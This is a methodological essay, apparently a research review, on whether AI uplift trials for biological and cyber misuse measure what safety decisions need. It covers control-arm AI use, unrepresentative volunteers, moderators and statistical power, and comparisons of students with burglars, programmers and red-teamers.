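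If a research team knew the share of control participants who had used AI (c), it could correct the measured difference by dividing it by 1 − c. In the example with 24%, this corrects 3.04 points to the true 4. If the participants who cheat would gain more or less from AI than the others, the corrected figure applies only to those who kept to the rules. The correction also depends on an accurate estimate of c, and Rilla and colleagues report that software classifiers, behavioural signs and participants' own admissions give different answers about how common AI use is.

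## Does the measured effect depend on who volunteers?

Pay affects who joins a study and how hard they work. If the volunteers differ from the target population in a trait that changes how much AI helps, such as prior training, the measured effect will be wrong for that population, and a short formula gives the size of the error.

Let x stand for a type of user, and let t(x) be the effect of the assistant on that type. Let s(x) be the type's share of the sample and p(x) its share of the target population. The study estimates one average, and the decision needs another:

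study's average = sum over all types of s(x) × t(x)

target's average = sum over all types of p(x) × t(x)

Subtracting the second from the first gives the error:

error = sum over all types of [s(x) − p(x)] × t(x)

In the invented example below, the types are levels of AI proficiency, meaning skill at getting useful and correct help from a model.

| AI proficiency | Effect of AI | Share of sample | Share of target | Contribution to error |
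|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 points | 60% | 20% | +0.8 |
| Middle | 10 points | 30% | 40% | −1.0 |
| High | 25 points | 10% | 40% | −7.5 |

The average gain is 6.7 percentage points in the study and 14.4 in the target population. Nearly all of this 7.7-point underestimate is due to the shortage of highly proficient people among the volunteers. Recruiting another thousand volunteers in the same proportions would only narrow the confidence interval around 6.7.

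The error is zero if the shares match, because every bracket is then zero. It is also zero if the effect is the same for everyone. For example, if the effect is 10 points for all three types, the error is 10 times the sum of the brackets, which is always zero because both sets of shares add up to 100%.

A team that doesn't know the effect for each type can still set an upper limit on the error. The team would have to replace 40% of its participants to make this sample match the target. The error is at most that fraction times the gap between the largest and smallest effects, here 0.4 × 23 = 9.2 points. If the effects ranged only from 8 to 12 points, the limit for the same sample would be 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 points.

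### Reweighting, and the people who are not there

If the researchers know both sets of shares, they can correct the average by reweighting. In the example, they would give each participant with low proficiency a weight of 1/3, each one in the middle 4/3, and each highly proficient one 4. The weighted average is 14.4.

The correction costs precision. In a trial of 200 people, only 20 would be highly proficient, about ten in each arm, and they would carry 40% of the weight. If scores vary equally within each type, the reweighted estimate is about as precise as one from:

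200 ÷ (0.2²/0.6 + 0.4²/0.3 + 0.4²/0.1) = 200 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 91 people

Reweighting cannot work when a type is missing from the sample. If nobody in the sample were highly proficient, the weight for that type would be 40% divided by zero. The team could ignore the type and reweight the other two, which gives 7.3 points. Or it could extend the trend from 2 to 10 points and guess 18 for the missing type, which gives 11.6. The true answer is still 14.4, but the team could not tell from its data which estimate was closer.

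A study can easily miss rare types of people. If 1% of volunteers are of a certain type, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them. People who intend harm are presumably missing from every uplift study, however large.

The researchers also have to know which characteristics matter and how common they are in the target population. Neither the historical cases nor the misuse reports show how common they are among attackers. Researchers can reweight a sample of students to match the general public, but the result would then apply to the general public rather than to attackers.

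### AI proficiency as a moderator

Participants' proficiency with AI plausibly affects how much uplift a study measures, because people with the same access to a model can get very different help from it. An interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that someone who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning to use it.

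If that is right, the target population is also changing. Another interviewee distinguished how well people can use AI for a task today from how well they will use a model a few years after its release, with more practice. Safety decisions often depend on the later skill level. In the invented example, if practice moved the target population to 10% low, 30% middle and 60% high, its average gain would rise from 14.4 to 18.2 points with no change in the model. Trials don't measure the effect of this later practice, because participants have only the skills they bring and what the team teaches them.

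There is little direct evidence that proficiency changes uplift. Subgroup analyses in the Cambridge laboratory trial found no significant effect on uplift from proficiency or any other moderator tested. But trials of that size are bad at detecting moderators.

Suppose N participants are split evenly between two arms, and their scores have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of the measured uplift, which indicates how far chance typically throws it off, is:

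2σ ÷ √N

Now divide the participants into two equal groups, such as biology students and everyone else, and measure the uplift in each. Each estimate rests on half as many people. Comparing the two estimates adds their uncertainties together, so the standard error of the difference between them is:

4σ ÷ √N

The standard error of the difference in effect between two equal-sized groups is twice that of the main effect, and halving a standard error takes four times as many people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the same rule of thumb, that detecting a difference as big as the main effect takes about four times the sample needed to detect the main effect itself. If the difference is half as big, a trial needs 16 times the sample.

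Unequal groups make matters worse. When only 10% of the sample belongs to the group of interest, even a difference as big as the main effect takes about 11 times as many people. If 200 participants are just enough to detect the uplift itself, the requirements are:

| Difference between the groups | Size of smaller group | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| As big as the main effect | 50% | 800 |
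| Half as big | 50% | 3,200 |
| As big as the main effect | 10% | About 2,200 |

The median study that Paskov and colleagues heard about had 110 participants.

Very strong moderators are an exception. In the invented example, highly proficient people gain 25 points and everybody else averages 4.7, a difference three times the measured uplift. A trial could detect that difference with only about 20% more people than it needs to detect the uplift itself. A null result from a reasonably large trial is therefore some evidence against a moderator that strong, but much weaker evidence against one that would bias the measured uplift by two or three points.

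Researchers sometimes make the mistake of testing each subgroup separately and reporting that AI helped one but not the other. If AI helps biology students and others equally, but the trial has 300 students and 50 others, the result may well be statistically significant only for the students. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends naming the subgroups before the trial starts and testing directly whether the effect differs between them. It also recommends requiring a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new claims, which by the usual formula takes 70% more participants.

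### The case for students and online workers

Political scientists have argued about student samples for decades, and some think the worry is exaggerated. In *Students as Experimental Participants*, Druckman and Kam (2009) argue that the burden of proof is on critics, who should name the characteristic that makes students respond differently rather than just object that the participants are students.

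They illustrate the point with a simulation of a persuasive message. The message shifts loosely held views by 5 units and has no effect on firmly settled ones. Each simulated experiment has 200 participants, half of whom receive the message. In the student sample, 90% have loosely held views and 10% have settled ones. In a sample of delegates to a party convention, the proportions are reversed. A third sample, drawn at random from the public, clusters around the middle.

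When the analysis estimates only an average effect, the result is 4.5 for students, 2.5 for the public and 0.5 for the delegates, as the weighting formula implies. When it also includes the firmness of people's views as a moderator, the estimates from all three samples match the true pattern on average. The student and delegate samples even give more precise estimates of the moderator's effect than the random sample does, because their members are at the two extremes and are easier to compare. An unrepresentative sample can therefore be better than a representative one for testing whether something is a moderator.

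This is a good argument if the researchers know what the moderator is, measure it, and have at least some people at each end of its range. Druckman and Kam accept that an estimate that is right on average may be of little use if it is very uncertain. In their student sample, only about ten people with settled views would receive the message.

They also recommend comparing a sample with the target population only on traits that could plausibly change the effect. Kam did this for an experiment on party loyalties. Her students closely resembled a national survey sample in political awareness and in how much they enjoyed thinking, the two traits most likely to matter. An uplift team could likewise compare its recruits with other graduates on scientific training and AI proficiency, but it could not compare them with attackers.

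Evidence from real experiments is also fairly reassuring. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, reanalysed 27 survey experiments that researchers had run on nationally representative samples of Americans and then repeated on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The data included 101,745 responses. Earlier work had found similar average effects in the two kinds of sample. Coppock and his colleagues wanted to know whether this was because everybody responded alike, or because people responded differently in ways unrelated to who joins Mechanical Turk.

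They compared the effects in 16 subgroups defined by age, education, gender, race, ideology and party. The two versions differed significantly in 59 of 393 comparisons, or 15%. Chance alone would produce about 5%, so the samples did differ somewhat. But the versions never gave significant effects in opposite directions. Within each experiment, most subgroups had effects close to the overall average, and knowing which subgroups responded most in one version was little help in predicting which would do so in the other. Coppock and colleagues conclude that the samples agreed mainly because the effects varied little between people. (A later note, *Errata On Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018)*, lists 16 corrections, none of which changes an estimate.)

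The political scientist Brendan Nyhan took the paper to indicate that such variation is rare. *Treatment interactions can be hard to estimate from data* (2019), a blog post, replied that all effects vary, so the question is by how much. That seems the better way to put it. The subgroups in these experiments were fairly small, and Coppock and colleagues expect that larger samples would show clear differences, though not large ones.

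Larger differences do occur. *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, an analysis of experiments on the spread of misinformation, found a significantly larger effect on Mechanical Turk than in more representative samples (p = 0.032). The estimated difference (0.033) was about as large as the whole effect in the more representative samples (0.030). The prompts worked in both kinds of sample, but someone relying on Mechanical Turk alone might have expected about twice the effect found in the more representative samples.

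### Do results about opinions carry over to skill?

The 27 experiments mostly tested how a short text or similar stimulus changes people's attitudes. There are several reasons to expect effects to vary more when the treatment is an AI assistant and the outcome is success at a difficult task.

Participants in an uplift study partly create their own treatment, whereas everyone in the treatment group of a survey experiment reads the same paragraph. Two people given the same model get different help from it if one asks vague questions and accepts the first answer, while the other uploads photographs, asks for sources and notices a contradiction.

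Success rates also have a floor and a ceiling. Suppose AI multiplies everyone's odds of success by four. Someone with a 1% chance of success would rise to about 4%, someone with a 20% chance to 50%, and someone with a 90% chance to about 97%. These are gains of about 3, 30 and 7 percentage points, so people who start in the middle gain most even though everyone's odds rise by the same factor. Since participants in skilled work often start from very different levels, a difference in prior skill between the sample and the target population can change the measured gain a lot.

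The subgroups Coppock and colleagues compared were also demographic. Their finding that men and women respond similarly to an argument about taxation, say, is little help in judging whether a trained biologist and a film graduate gain equally from a chatbot. And the representative samples still consisted of people who had agreed to join a survey panel, so the comparison doesn't cover people who would never volunteer for research.

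There seem to be no comparisons of similar quality for skilled tasks. OpenAI's 2024 trial had both biologists and students, but the two groups used different versions of the model. A study would settle the question by giving the same skilled task and the same assistant to several kinds of recruits, with enough of each to compare them. Until someone runs one, the survey evidence can reasonably be taken only as a warning against dismissing student samples out of hand.

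The burden of proof looks different here too. Another team can correct a political scientist's wrong generalisation from students in a later paper, but if a developer wrongly concludes from students that a model gives little help with biological weapons, the correction might come after the model's release. The developer should therefore want positive reasons to think the sample is good enough, even if critics can't yet name the moderator.

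### The case against narrow samples

The best-known criticism of narrow samples is *The Weirdest People in the World?* (2010) by Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan. They reviewed comparisons between populations and found that people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies were often unusual, with American undergraduates among the most unusual. For example, American students were strongly affected by a visual illusion in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, whereas foragers from the Kalahari were hardly affected. They argued that nobody should assume a result from students holds for humanity when even the perception of a line differs that much.

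*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) samples among the threats to trials of AI. The criticism applies only in part to uplift studies, because many of the people whom safety policies describe are educated and live in rich countries. A science student in Boston is more like them than like a Kalahari forager. Language and schooling might still matter. OpenAI, for example, admitted only US citizens and permanent residents to its study, so its result may not hold for someone who learned science in another language and uses that language to question the model.

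Selection can also happen before recruitment, when an organisation decides to host a study. Hunt Allcott's *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015) analyses 111 randomized trials, covering 8.6 million households, of letters that tell American households how their energy use compares with their neighbours'. Predictions based on the first ten trials substantially overstated the savings in the 101 that followed, even though they used detailed data about the households. The early trials took place in more environmentalist areas, where people responded more strongly, and energy companies had started with customers who used a lot of energy and had more to save.

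Allcott's first ten trials were large, randomized and in rough agreement that the letters worked, but together they gave a misleading forecast. This limits another of Druckman and Kam's arguments, that researchers should judge external validity across a series of studies rather than fault a single study for its sample. A series helps only if the studies differ in the relevant way. Ten uplift trials at well-equipped universities near AI companies could all share the same bias, and their agreement would make the biased result look reliable.

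His example doesn't show that every early trial overstates its effect. Energy companies had reason to start where the letters would save the most energy. A university that hosts an uplift trial is more likely to be chosen for its laboratory, its ethics board or a researcher's contacts, and it is unclear whether any of these are linked to larger or smaller effects of AI.

### What ten employees at Los Alamos can show

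Another response is to stop treating the average effect as the goal. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a 2025 pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, takes this view. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried a standard three-day exercise in which harmless bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

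On the first attempt, three of the five participants with AI completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this favourable to AI about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. The final measurement confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without. Staff had helped participants who were stuck, so it is hard to know what either group would have managed alone.

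The team doesn't claim to have measured uplift. It thinks a truly representative sample is probably impossible for this kind of study, and that researchers should aim to learn how uplift works and how different people use AI, rather than to show that uplift occurs in one population and not in another. This means recording each participant's background and watching closely what they do. The team favors a varied group because it shows more ways of using the assistant, but concedes that learning enough about a very varied group takes far more people.

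While developing the study, the team let volunteers use a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Someone unfamiliar with the equipment, whether a student or an attacker, could waste time looking for the button, while an experienced technician would ignore the advice. An observation like this gives researchers a reason to expect the effect to depend on laboratory experience, and to measure that experience in a larger trial.

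But we can understand how AI helps without knowing how much it helps. The team argues that regulators and designers don't currently need a single unambiguous answer. That is hard to reconcile with the developers' capability thresholds, because a company applying a threshold has to compare two groups, at least implicitly, whenever it uses a result from one to make a decision about the other.

The team is also wary of paying participants. It suggests that pay might imitate a malicious actor's motivation, but could also attract people who are there for the money and approach the experiment in a skewed way. It expects most future studies to use college students, who it thinks are already motivated and familiar with AI.

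### Programmers who would not work without AI

The effect of AI can influence who volunteers. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tried to update a study of experienced open-source programmers. The earlier study used data from February to June 2025 and paid $150 an hour. It found that tasks took 19% longer when programmers could use AI (interval: 2% to 39%).

The new study began in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who came from a wider range of projects. METR now paid participants $50 an hour. Participants described each task before starting it, and METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for that task. The study included more than 800 tasks.

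| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original programmers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Some of the same programmers, later study | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New recruits, later study | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR regards the later figures as unreliable, mainly because some programmers and tasks were missing from the study. More programmers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, explaining, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." Some also left tasks unfinished when they were assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

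The weighting formula works for tasks as well as people. Suppose that AI saves 4% of the time on the tasks that programmers submit, that they withhold one task in five, and that AI would save 60% on those. The average saving over all their work would be:

(0.8 × 4%) + (0.2 × 60%) = 15.2%

Randomly assigning the submitted tasks cannot recover the difference, because the withheld tasks are never randomly assigned. The figures for withheld tasks are invented, and METR has no measurements of real withheld tasks. METR believes its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true benefit. It also believes programmers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

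The case for a lower bound assumes that people who expect to gain most from AI really do gain most. That is plausible, particularly for the 20-hour tasks, but not certain, because METR's earlier study showed that programmers' estimates of their own speed-up can be quite unreliable. Some may refuse to work without AI because it makes the work more pleasant, even if it saves them little time. METR also notes that the missing programmers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits how far off the estimate can be.

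Based on its interviews and surveys, METR attributes this mainly to the programmers' higher expectations of AI, and thinks the lower pay rate probably contributed. It is unclear how much the pay cut mattered, because the rate, the AI tools and the mix of projects all changed between the two studies and the results can't separate their effects.

In most uplift studies about biological or cyber threats, the researchers set the tasks, so participants can't withhold any, but people can still decline to join. Volunteers must accept the chance of working without AI, which in the Cambridge trial could mean 39 sessions. That is a much larger sacrifice for somebody who uses a chatbot for everything than for somebody who rarely uses one. As more people come to rely on AI, the most proficient users could become more common in the target population but rarer among volunteers, which would produce the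 kind of mismatch in the invented example. Higher pay might bring some of them back. It is unknown whether biology trials have already lost participants in this way, because their published accounts generally describe the people who joined and seldom explain why others didn't.

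## Can people who mean no harm stand in for people who do?

Even if a research team could match its participants to attackers on scientific training and AI proficiency, only the attackers would mean to hurt people. Malice doesn't by itself make anyone better or worse at following a chatbot's advice, but it usually goes with a different way of working. An attacker pursues a private goal in secret, for as long as they choose, while a participant works under a research team's rules. The Cambridge laboratory trial is a good example because Hong and colleagues describe its rules in unusual detail.

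| | Attacker | Cambridge participant |
|---|---|---|
| Time | As long as they persist, at any hour | 39 four-hour sessions, with no study of related topics in between |
| Method | Any that might work | Fixed exercises with set pass marks |
| Help from people | Accomplices, or experts who don't know the purpose | None (email and messaging blocked, forums read-only) |
| Materials | Must find and pay for them | A stocked laboratory |
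| Secrecy | Essential | Unnecessary |
| Model's safeguards | On, unless evaded | Safety classifiers off |
| Observation | Avoids it | Chats and searches recorded |

Each row could change how much the assistant helps, and some could change it in either direction.

### Months of trying, and the option of giving up

Extra time affects the two usual measures of uplift in opposite ways. If someone has the same chance p of succeeding in any month, and the months are independent, the chance of at least one success in n months is:

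1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The invented figures below assume a monthly chance of 1% without AI and 3% with it.

| Months of work | Without AI | With AI | Risk ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 5.9% | 3.0 | 3.9 points |
| 24 | 21.4% | 51.9% | 2.4 | 30.4 points |
| 60 | 45.3% | 83.9% | 1.9 | 38.6 points |

A two-month trial would overstate the ratio for someone who keeps trying for five years and understate the difference by a factor of ten. The table shows only the general pattern, because real months aren't independent. People learn from failure, and they run out of money.

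An AI assistant may also affect when attackers give up. Someone might quit after six months without AI but continue for twelve with it, encouraged by partial progress. With the same monthly chances as before, AI would then raise their overall chance of success from 5.9% to 30.6%, a ratio of 5.2. If they worked for six months either way, the ratio would be 2.9. The Cambridge trial was poorly suited to detecting this effect because it paid by the hour and most people in both arms stayed to the end.

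The study's questionnaires offer a hint that mid-2025 models didn't give novices much extra reason to persevere. People with and without AI reported similar frustration and effort throughout. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with AI came to think less of its help, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

### A free choice of method

An attacker can choose a different task from the one a study tests. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that to study anything, researchers must artificially narrow the possible routes, and that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on others.

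This restriction can make the measured uplift too low or too high. Suppose two routes lead to the same harm. The first succeeds 2% of the time without AI and 3% with it, and the second 1% without AI and 8% with it. Someone free to choose would take the first route without AI and the second with it, so their chance of success would rise from 2% to 8%, a ratio of 4. A trial of the first route would give a ratio of 1.5, and a trial of the second would give 8.

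The calculation assumes that attackers know which method suits them best. A novice may not, and an assistant's advice on which to choose could be among the most useful help it gives, or among the most damaging to the plan if it steers the novice towards something too ambitious. A trial that assigns the method doesn't measure the effect of this advice.

Participants also know what counts as success. Vaccaro and colleagues give this as one reason findings about AI in ordinary work may not carry over to misuse, where people pursue hostile aims by hidden methods rather than work to clear criteria. In Cambridge, participants knew the pass marks and could send several DNA samples a day for analysis, receiving results within 24 hours. Quick feedback helps people in both arms find their mistakes. Without it, correct advice from an assistant would help more, but wrong advice would go unnoticed for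 longer.

### Secrecy, accomplices and refusals

The Cambridge ban on outside help is artificial for an honest student, who would naturally ask someone knowledgeable when stuck. It is fairly realistic for a lone attacker, because a strange question to a professor or on a forum might attract attention. The control arm may therefore resemble a secretive attacker more than an ordinary student.

A trial of isolated individuals is a poor model of a group. A knowledgeable accomplice can supply much of what a chatbot would, which reduces uplift by raising the success rate without AI. The same accomplice can also spot the chatbot's errors, which increases uplift where errors are the main obstacle. The trial can't show which effect is larger.

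Secrecy also affects how an attacker uses the model. Developers monitor their services and ban people, as the misuse cases show, so a cautious attacker might disguise the purpose of a question or leave out details that would identify the project. Vaguer questions tend to get less useful answers. A study participant has no reason to hold back, and can describe the whole problem and include photographs.

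Fear of arrest can make people cut a crime short. Nee et al. (2019) describe an experiment by van Gelder and colleagues in which undergraduates committed burglaries in virtual reality. When the risk of being caught was higher, the students stole fewer items and left sooner, even though nobody could arrest them. Real risk presumably has a stronger effect, at least on people who notice it. An attacker who fears arrest might skip a useful purchase or a test run. It is not known whether this hinders people with AI more than people without it.

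Refusals are easier to analyse. Suppose safeguards prevent a share r of attackers from getting any useful help, and don't affect the rest. Then:

average gain with safeguards = (1 − r) × average gain without them

If a trial with safeguards off finds a gain of 4 percentage points, and safeguards stop half of attackers, the average gain among attackers is 2 points. But people who are refused can rephrase, wait or switch to another model, so the share stopped for good may be much smaller than the share ever refused. Refusals can also become more common after a model changes, as one practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues found.

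Leaving safeguards on doesn't fully solve the problem, because participants usually work on a harmless substitute. A model may answer questions about a harmless virus that it would refuse about a dangerous one. Most participants in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reported little trouble with safeguards, which is evidence that the safeguards of the time were weak for those questions. It is weaker evidence of how safeguards would affect an attacker's whole project, which would involve a long series of requests and the risk of losing the account.

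### What a stocked laboratory leaves out

The Cambridge trial tested whether participants could choose the right materials, but not whether they could obtain them. If an attack requires both getting the materials and doing the laboratory work, then:

chance of success = chance of getting the materials × chance of succeeding in the laboratory afterwards

If AI raises the second chance from 5% to 10%, and one attacker in ten gets the materials with or without AI, the overall chance goes from 0.5% to 1%. The ratio is still 2, but the difference shrinks from 5 percentage points to half a point. If AI also doubled the chance of getting the materials, the overall chance would go from 0.5% to 2%. The true ratio would then be 4, and a laboratory trial would have found only half of it.

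A team can test the missing steps separately, as Anthropic tried to do in its written trials on acquisition. But multiplying the results of separate trials is risky, because people who are good at one step may also be good at another.

### Differences in level and differences in response

These arguments explain how stand-ins could mislead, but they aren't evidence that stand-ins do. Nobody has compared recruits with biological attackers, though other fields have compared stand-ins with the people they represent. The two groups can differ in two ways. Stand-ins may perform better or worse overall than the real population (a difference in level), or a treatment may change their performance more or less than it changes the real population's (a difference in response).

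Suppose students succeed 2% of the time without AI and 4% with it, while attackers succeed 10% of the time without it and 12% with it. Both groups gain 2 percentage points, so a trial of students would correctly estimate the attackers' gain in points. It would overstate their relative gain, because AI doubles the students' success rate but multiplies the attackers' by only 1.2. If attackers instead went from 10% to 30%, the students' 2-point gain would greatly understate the attackers' 20-point gain. Most comparisons of stand-ins with real populations cover levels, such as success rates, rather than the effect of a treatment, because measuring an effect requires giving the same treatment to some members of each group and withholding it from others.

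### Burglars and students on a virtual street

Criminologists can recruit real burglars as volunteers in prison. In the smallest of these studies, *New methods for examining expertise in burglars*, six former burglars and six students carried out mock burglaries in a real house and in a simple computer version of it. Each group behaved almost identically in the two settings, which suggests that a simulation can preserve how people go about the task. The burglars came in at the back, took systematic routes and stole fewer but more valuable things than the students, who came in at the front and wandered.

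Nee et al. then had 161 men in Britain each choose one of five simulated terraced houses on a laptop and burgle it.

| | Burglars (56) | Other offenders (50) | Non-offenders (55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance walked before entering | 115 m | 95 m | 80 m |
| Chose an end-of-terrace house | 73% | 44% | 49% |
| Entered at the rear | 52% | 38% | 31% |
| Items stolen | 15 | 17 | 20 |
| Value stolen | €2,571 | €2,597 | €2,927 |

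The burglars surveyed more of the street in about the same time and took lighter, smaller goods. About a quarter of them found the three most valuable small items, which were hidden in a filing cabinet, compared with about one in nine non-offenders. Yet the total value of what the two groups stole was not significantly different, so the larger sample did not reproduce the more valuable haul of the six former burglars. Non-offenders would therefore seem to be good stand-ins if a researcher measured only the value of the haul, but not if the researcher measured the choice of house.

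The middle group, the other offenders, helps separate malice from skill. They had broken the law, many of them violently, but had no experience of burglary. They chose end-of-terrace houses about as rarely as the non-offenders did, and on most other measures they fell between the burglars and the non-offenders without differing significantly from either. This fits the paper's explanation that burglars differ because they have practised burglary. The evidence is modest, since a study with 50 people in this group could easily miss a moderate difference.

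One result suggested that the exercise meant something different to people with a criminal past. On a scale where 10 was completely uncomfortable, burglars rated their discomfort at 5.2, other offenders at 4.7 and non-offenders at 2.5. The authors think the simulation reminded the prisoners of the circumstances of a crime but was a harmless task for everyone else. Participants in an uplift trial are in the same position as the non-offenders.

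All of this concerns level, whereas *Mere presence of informal guardians deters burglars* (van Sintemaartensdijk, van Gelder and colleagues, 2020) measured response in 181 burglars from four Dutch prisons and 172 male students. Wearing virtual-reality headsets, participants scouted a neighbourhood for a house to burgle. They were randomly assigned to meet no resident, a man absorbed in a phone call, a man who also watched them, or a man who watched and then asked whether he could help. Afterwards, they rated the neighbourhood on five-point scales.

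Burglars and students again differed overall. Burglars spent less time scouting, covered less ground and thought residents more likely to intervene. The paper reports that the effect of the three kinds of resident did not differ between burglars and students. But the two groups were analysed separately, and different ratings changed significantly in each. The table gives the average change when any resident was present, calculated from the published averages.

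| Rating | Change for burglars | Change for students | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of burgling there | +0.20 | +0.53 | 0.33 |
| Attractiveness as a target | −0.44 | −0.10 | 0.34 |
| Chance of being caught | +0.50 | +0.28 | 0.22 |
| Neighbours know and look out for each other | +0.25 | +0.34 | 0.09 |
| Willingness to burgle there now | +0.04 | −0.28 | 0.32 |

Chance could account for every one of these gaps between the burglars and the students. The students said a resident would put them off and the burglars did not, although the burglars found the area less attractive. The answers varied so widely that the 95% margin of error on these gaps is roughly 0.35 to 0.55 points, about as large as the changes themselves. The results are consistent with both groups responding identically or with one responding twice as strongly as the other, even though the study had more than 350 participants,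 more than most uplift trials.

*Assessing the deterrent effect of symbolic guardianship through neighbourhood watch signs* (van Sintemaartensdijk, van Gelder and colleagues, 2022) is a second paper on what appear to be the same 353 people. This time the researchers randomly varied whether the street had neighbourhood watch signs, police warning signs, both or neither, and tested directly whether burglars and students responded differently. Across 23 outcomes and two kinds of sign, only one of the 46 tests was significant. Burglars, but not students, picked a house nearer an exit when neighbourhood watch signs were up. Even that result disappeared when the researchers accounted for who had noticed the signs.

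This looks like good news for student samples, but the signs barely affected anyone. Only 72% of the people shown neighbourhood watch signs, and 60% of those shown police signs, reported having seen them. Two groups that both ignore a sign will respond to it equally, and that is weak evidence about a treatment as powerful as an AI assistant. (The largest difference in level in this paper is in the punishment that people expected, and the text and tables disagree about which group expected more.)

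The burglars in the Dutch study were also ten years older than the students on average, and fewer than half came from the Netherlands, compared with 81% of the students. A clear difference in response could therefore have come from age or background rather than criminal intent. The study also included only burglars whom the police had caught for some crime. The researchers point out that the most successful burglars are probably not in prison, but cite reviews that found similar decision-making among offenders inside and outside prison.

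### Passwords, programmers and professional hackers

Computer security researchers have made some of the same comparisons. *On the Ecological Validity of a Password Study* (Fahl et al., 2013) compared passwords that 645 members of a German university created for a study with the same people's real university passwords. Roughly 30% had not behaved as they did in real life. Because the people were the same, only the situation could explain the difference. Some had presumably put little effort into a password that protected nothing.

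The comparison shows that most people's study passwords were a reasonable guide to their real ones. It doesn't show whether advice or a new password rule would have changed both by the same amount. Still, it suggests that even if attackers did enrol in an uplift trial, a good share of them might not behave there as they would at home.

The best evidence on response comes from programmers. Alena Naiakshina and colleagues asked computer science students to write the user registration code for a website. They told half of them to store the passwords securely and gave the rest no such instruction. None of the students without the instruction stored the passwords securely. When asked why, many said they would have done so for a real company.

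The team also tested whether students can stand in for professional developers. In a 2019 study, they hired freelance developers online for a similar job, and like the students, the freelancers didn't store passwords securely unless told to. In *On Conducting Security Developer Studies with CS Students* (2020), they repeated the task with developers employed by companies in Germany. The company developers did better than both students and freelancers. But telling participants to store passwords securely made a significant difference in all three groups, and the effects found in students also held for the company developers.

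Studying only students would have correctly shown that the instruction works, but it would have given the wrong estimate of how often professionals store passwords securely. Each group had only a few dozen people, so the studies are better evidence that the instruction helps everyone than that it helps everyone equally. This limitation matters because a safety decision often depends on the size of the effect. The instruction also worked by reminding people of something, which requires less of them than working with an AI assistant for weeks.

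The Tularosa study, which Kimberly Ferguson-Walter and colleagues described in 2019, has the most impressive recruits of any study of attack so far. More than 130 professional red-teamers, who are paid to break into networks with the owner's permission, spent two days attacking a test network. The researchers varied whether the network contained decoy machines and whether they told participants that it might use deception. In a later analysis, the decoys hampered the attackers, most of all when they had also been warned.

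These red-teamers are much closer to real intruders in skill than students are. But the study had no real intruders to compare them with, so it can't show whether they differ in level or in response. There are reasons to suspect both. A red-teamer who trips an alarm loses some time, but a criminal may go to prison, so a warning about decoys might make a criminal more careful or persuade them to pick another victim, which the participants couldn't do.

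In these comparisons, stand-ins and the real population differ greatly in level, but no difference in their response to treatment is well established. Only the burglary and programming experiments tested response in both groups, and neither could rule out a difference big enough to matter. None of the treatments was a tool that made people more capable.

### Working under observation

Participants know that researchers are watching them, whereas attackers try hard to avoid being watched. Steven Levitt and John List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, argue that this scrutiny is one of several reasons why people behave differently in experiments than elsewhere. The others include moral considerations, the context of the decision, the size of the stakes, who chooses to take part, and limits on what participants may do and for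 how long. One of their main examples is List's work with sports card dealers. In an experiment, the dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more. This tendency was much weaker in the ordinary market, where the dealers didn't know that anyone was studying them.

Colin Camerer replied in *The Promise and Success of Lab-Field Generalizability in Experimental Economics*, first circulated in 2011. He reviewed studies that compared laboratory and field behaviour directly and re-examined List's data, which he thought gave weaker support than Levitt and List had claimed. He found no replicated evidence that laboratory results failed to carry over when researchers deliberately matched the laboratory closely to the field.

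Levitt and List wrote mainly about generosity and fairness, where people have an obvious reason to behave better when watched. Wanting to make a good impression doesn't give someone the skill to grow cells. Their argument therefore applies less to the skill that an uplift study measures than to the choices around it, such as whether to keep going, take a shortcut or break a safety rule.

Evidence is mixed even on whether being watched makes people more honest. Van Sintemaartensdijk and colleagues cite an experiment in which people put 2.76 times as much money in an honesty box when a picture of eyes hung above it, and another in which signs with staring eyes went up on a campus and bicycle thefts fell by 62% from the year before. But thefts can fall for other reasons, and two meta-analyses by Northover and colleagues in 2017 found that such pictures do not make people more generous overall.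 A picture is also a much weaker form of observation than a research team that records every message.

Observation biases uplift only if it affects the two arms differently, and it could. In Cambridge, a participant with AI might have been embarrassed to ask a recorded chatbot a very basic question, or might have used it more than they wanted to because that seemed to be the point of the study. The records don't suggest strong pressure to use it, since total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. In the control arm, the main effect of observation was probably to keep people to the rules. Only four of the 76 admitted to occasional use of AI for help with the study, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. (Others may have preferred not to admit it.)

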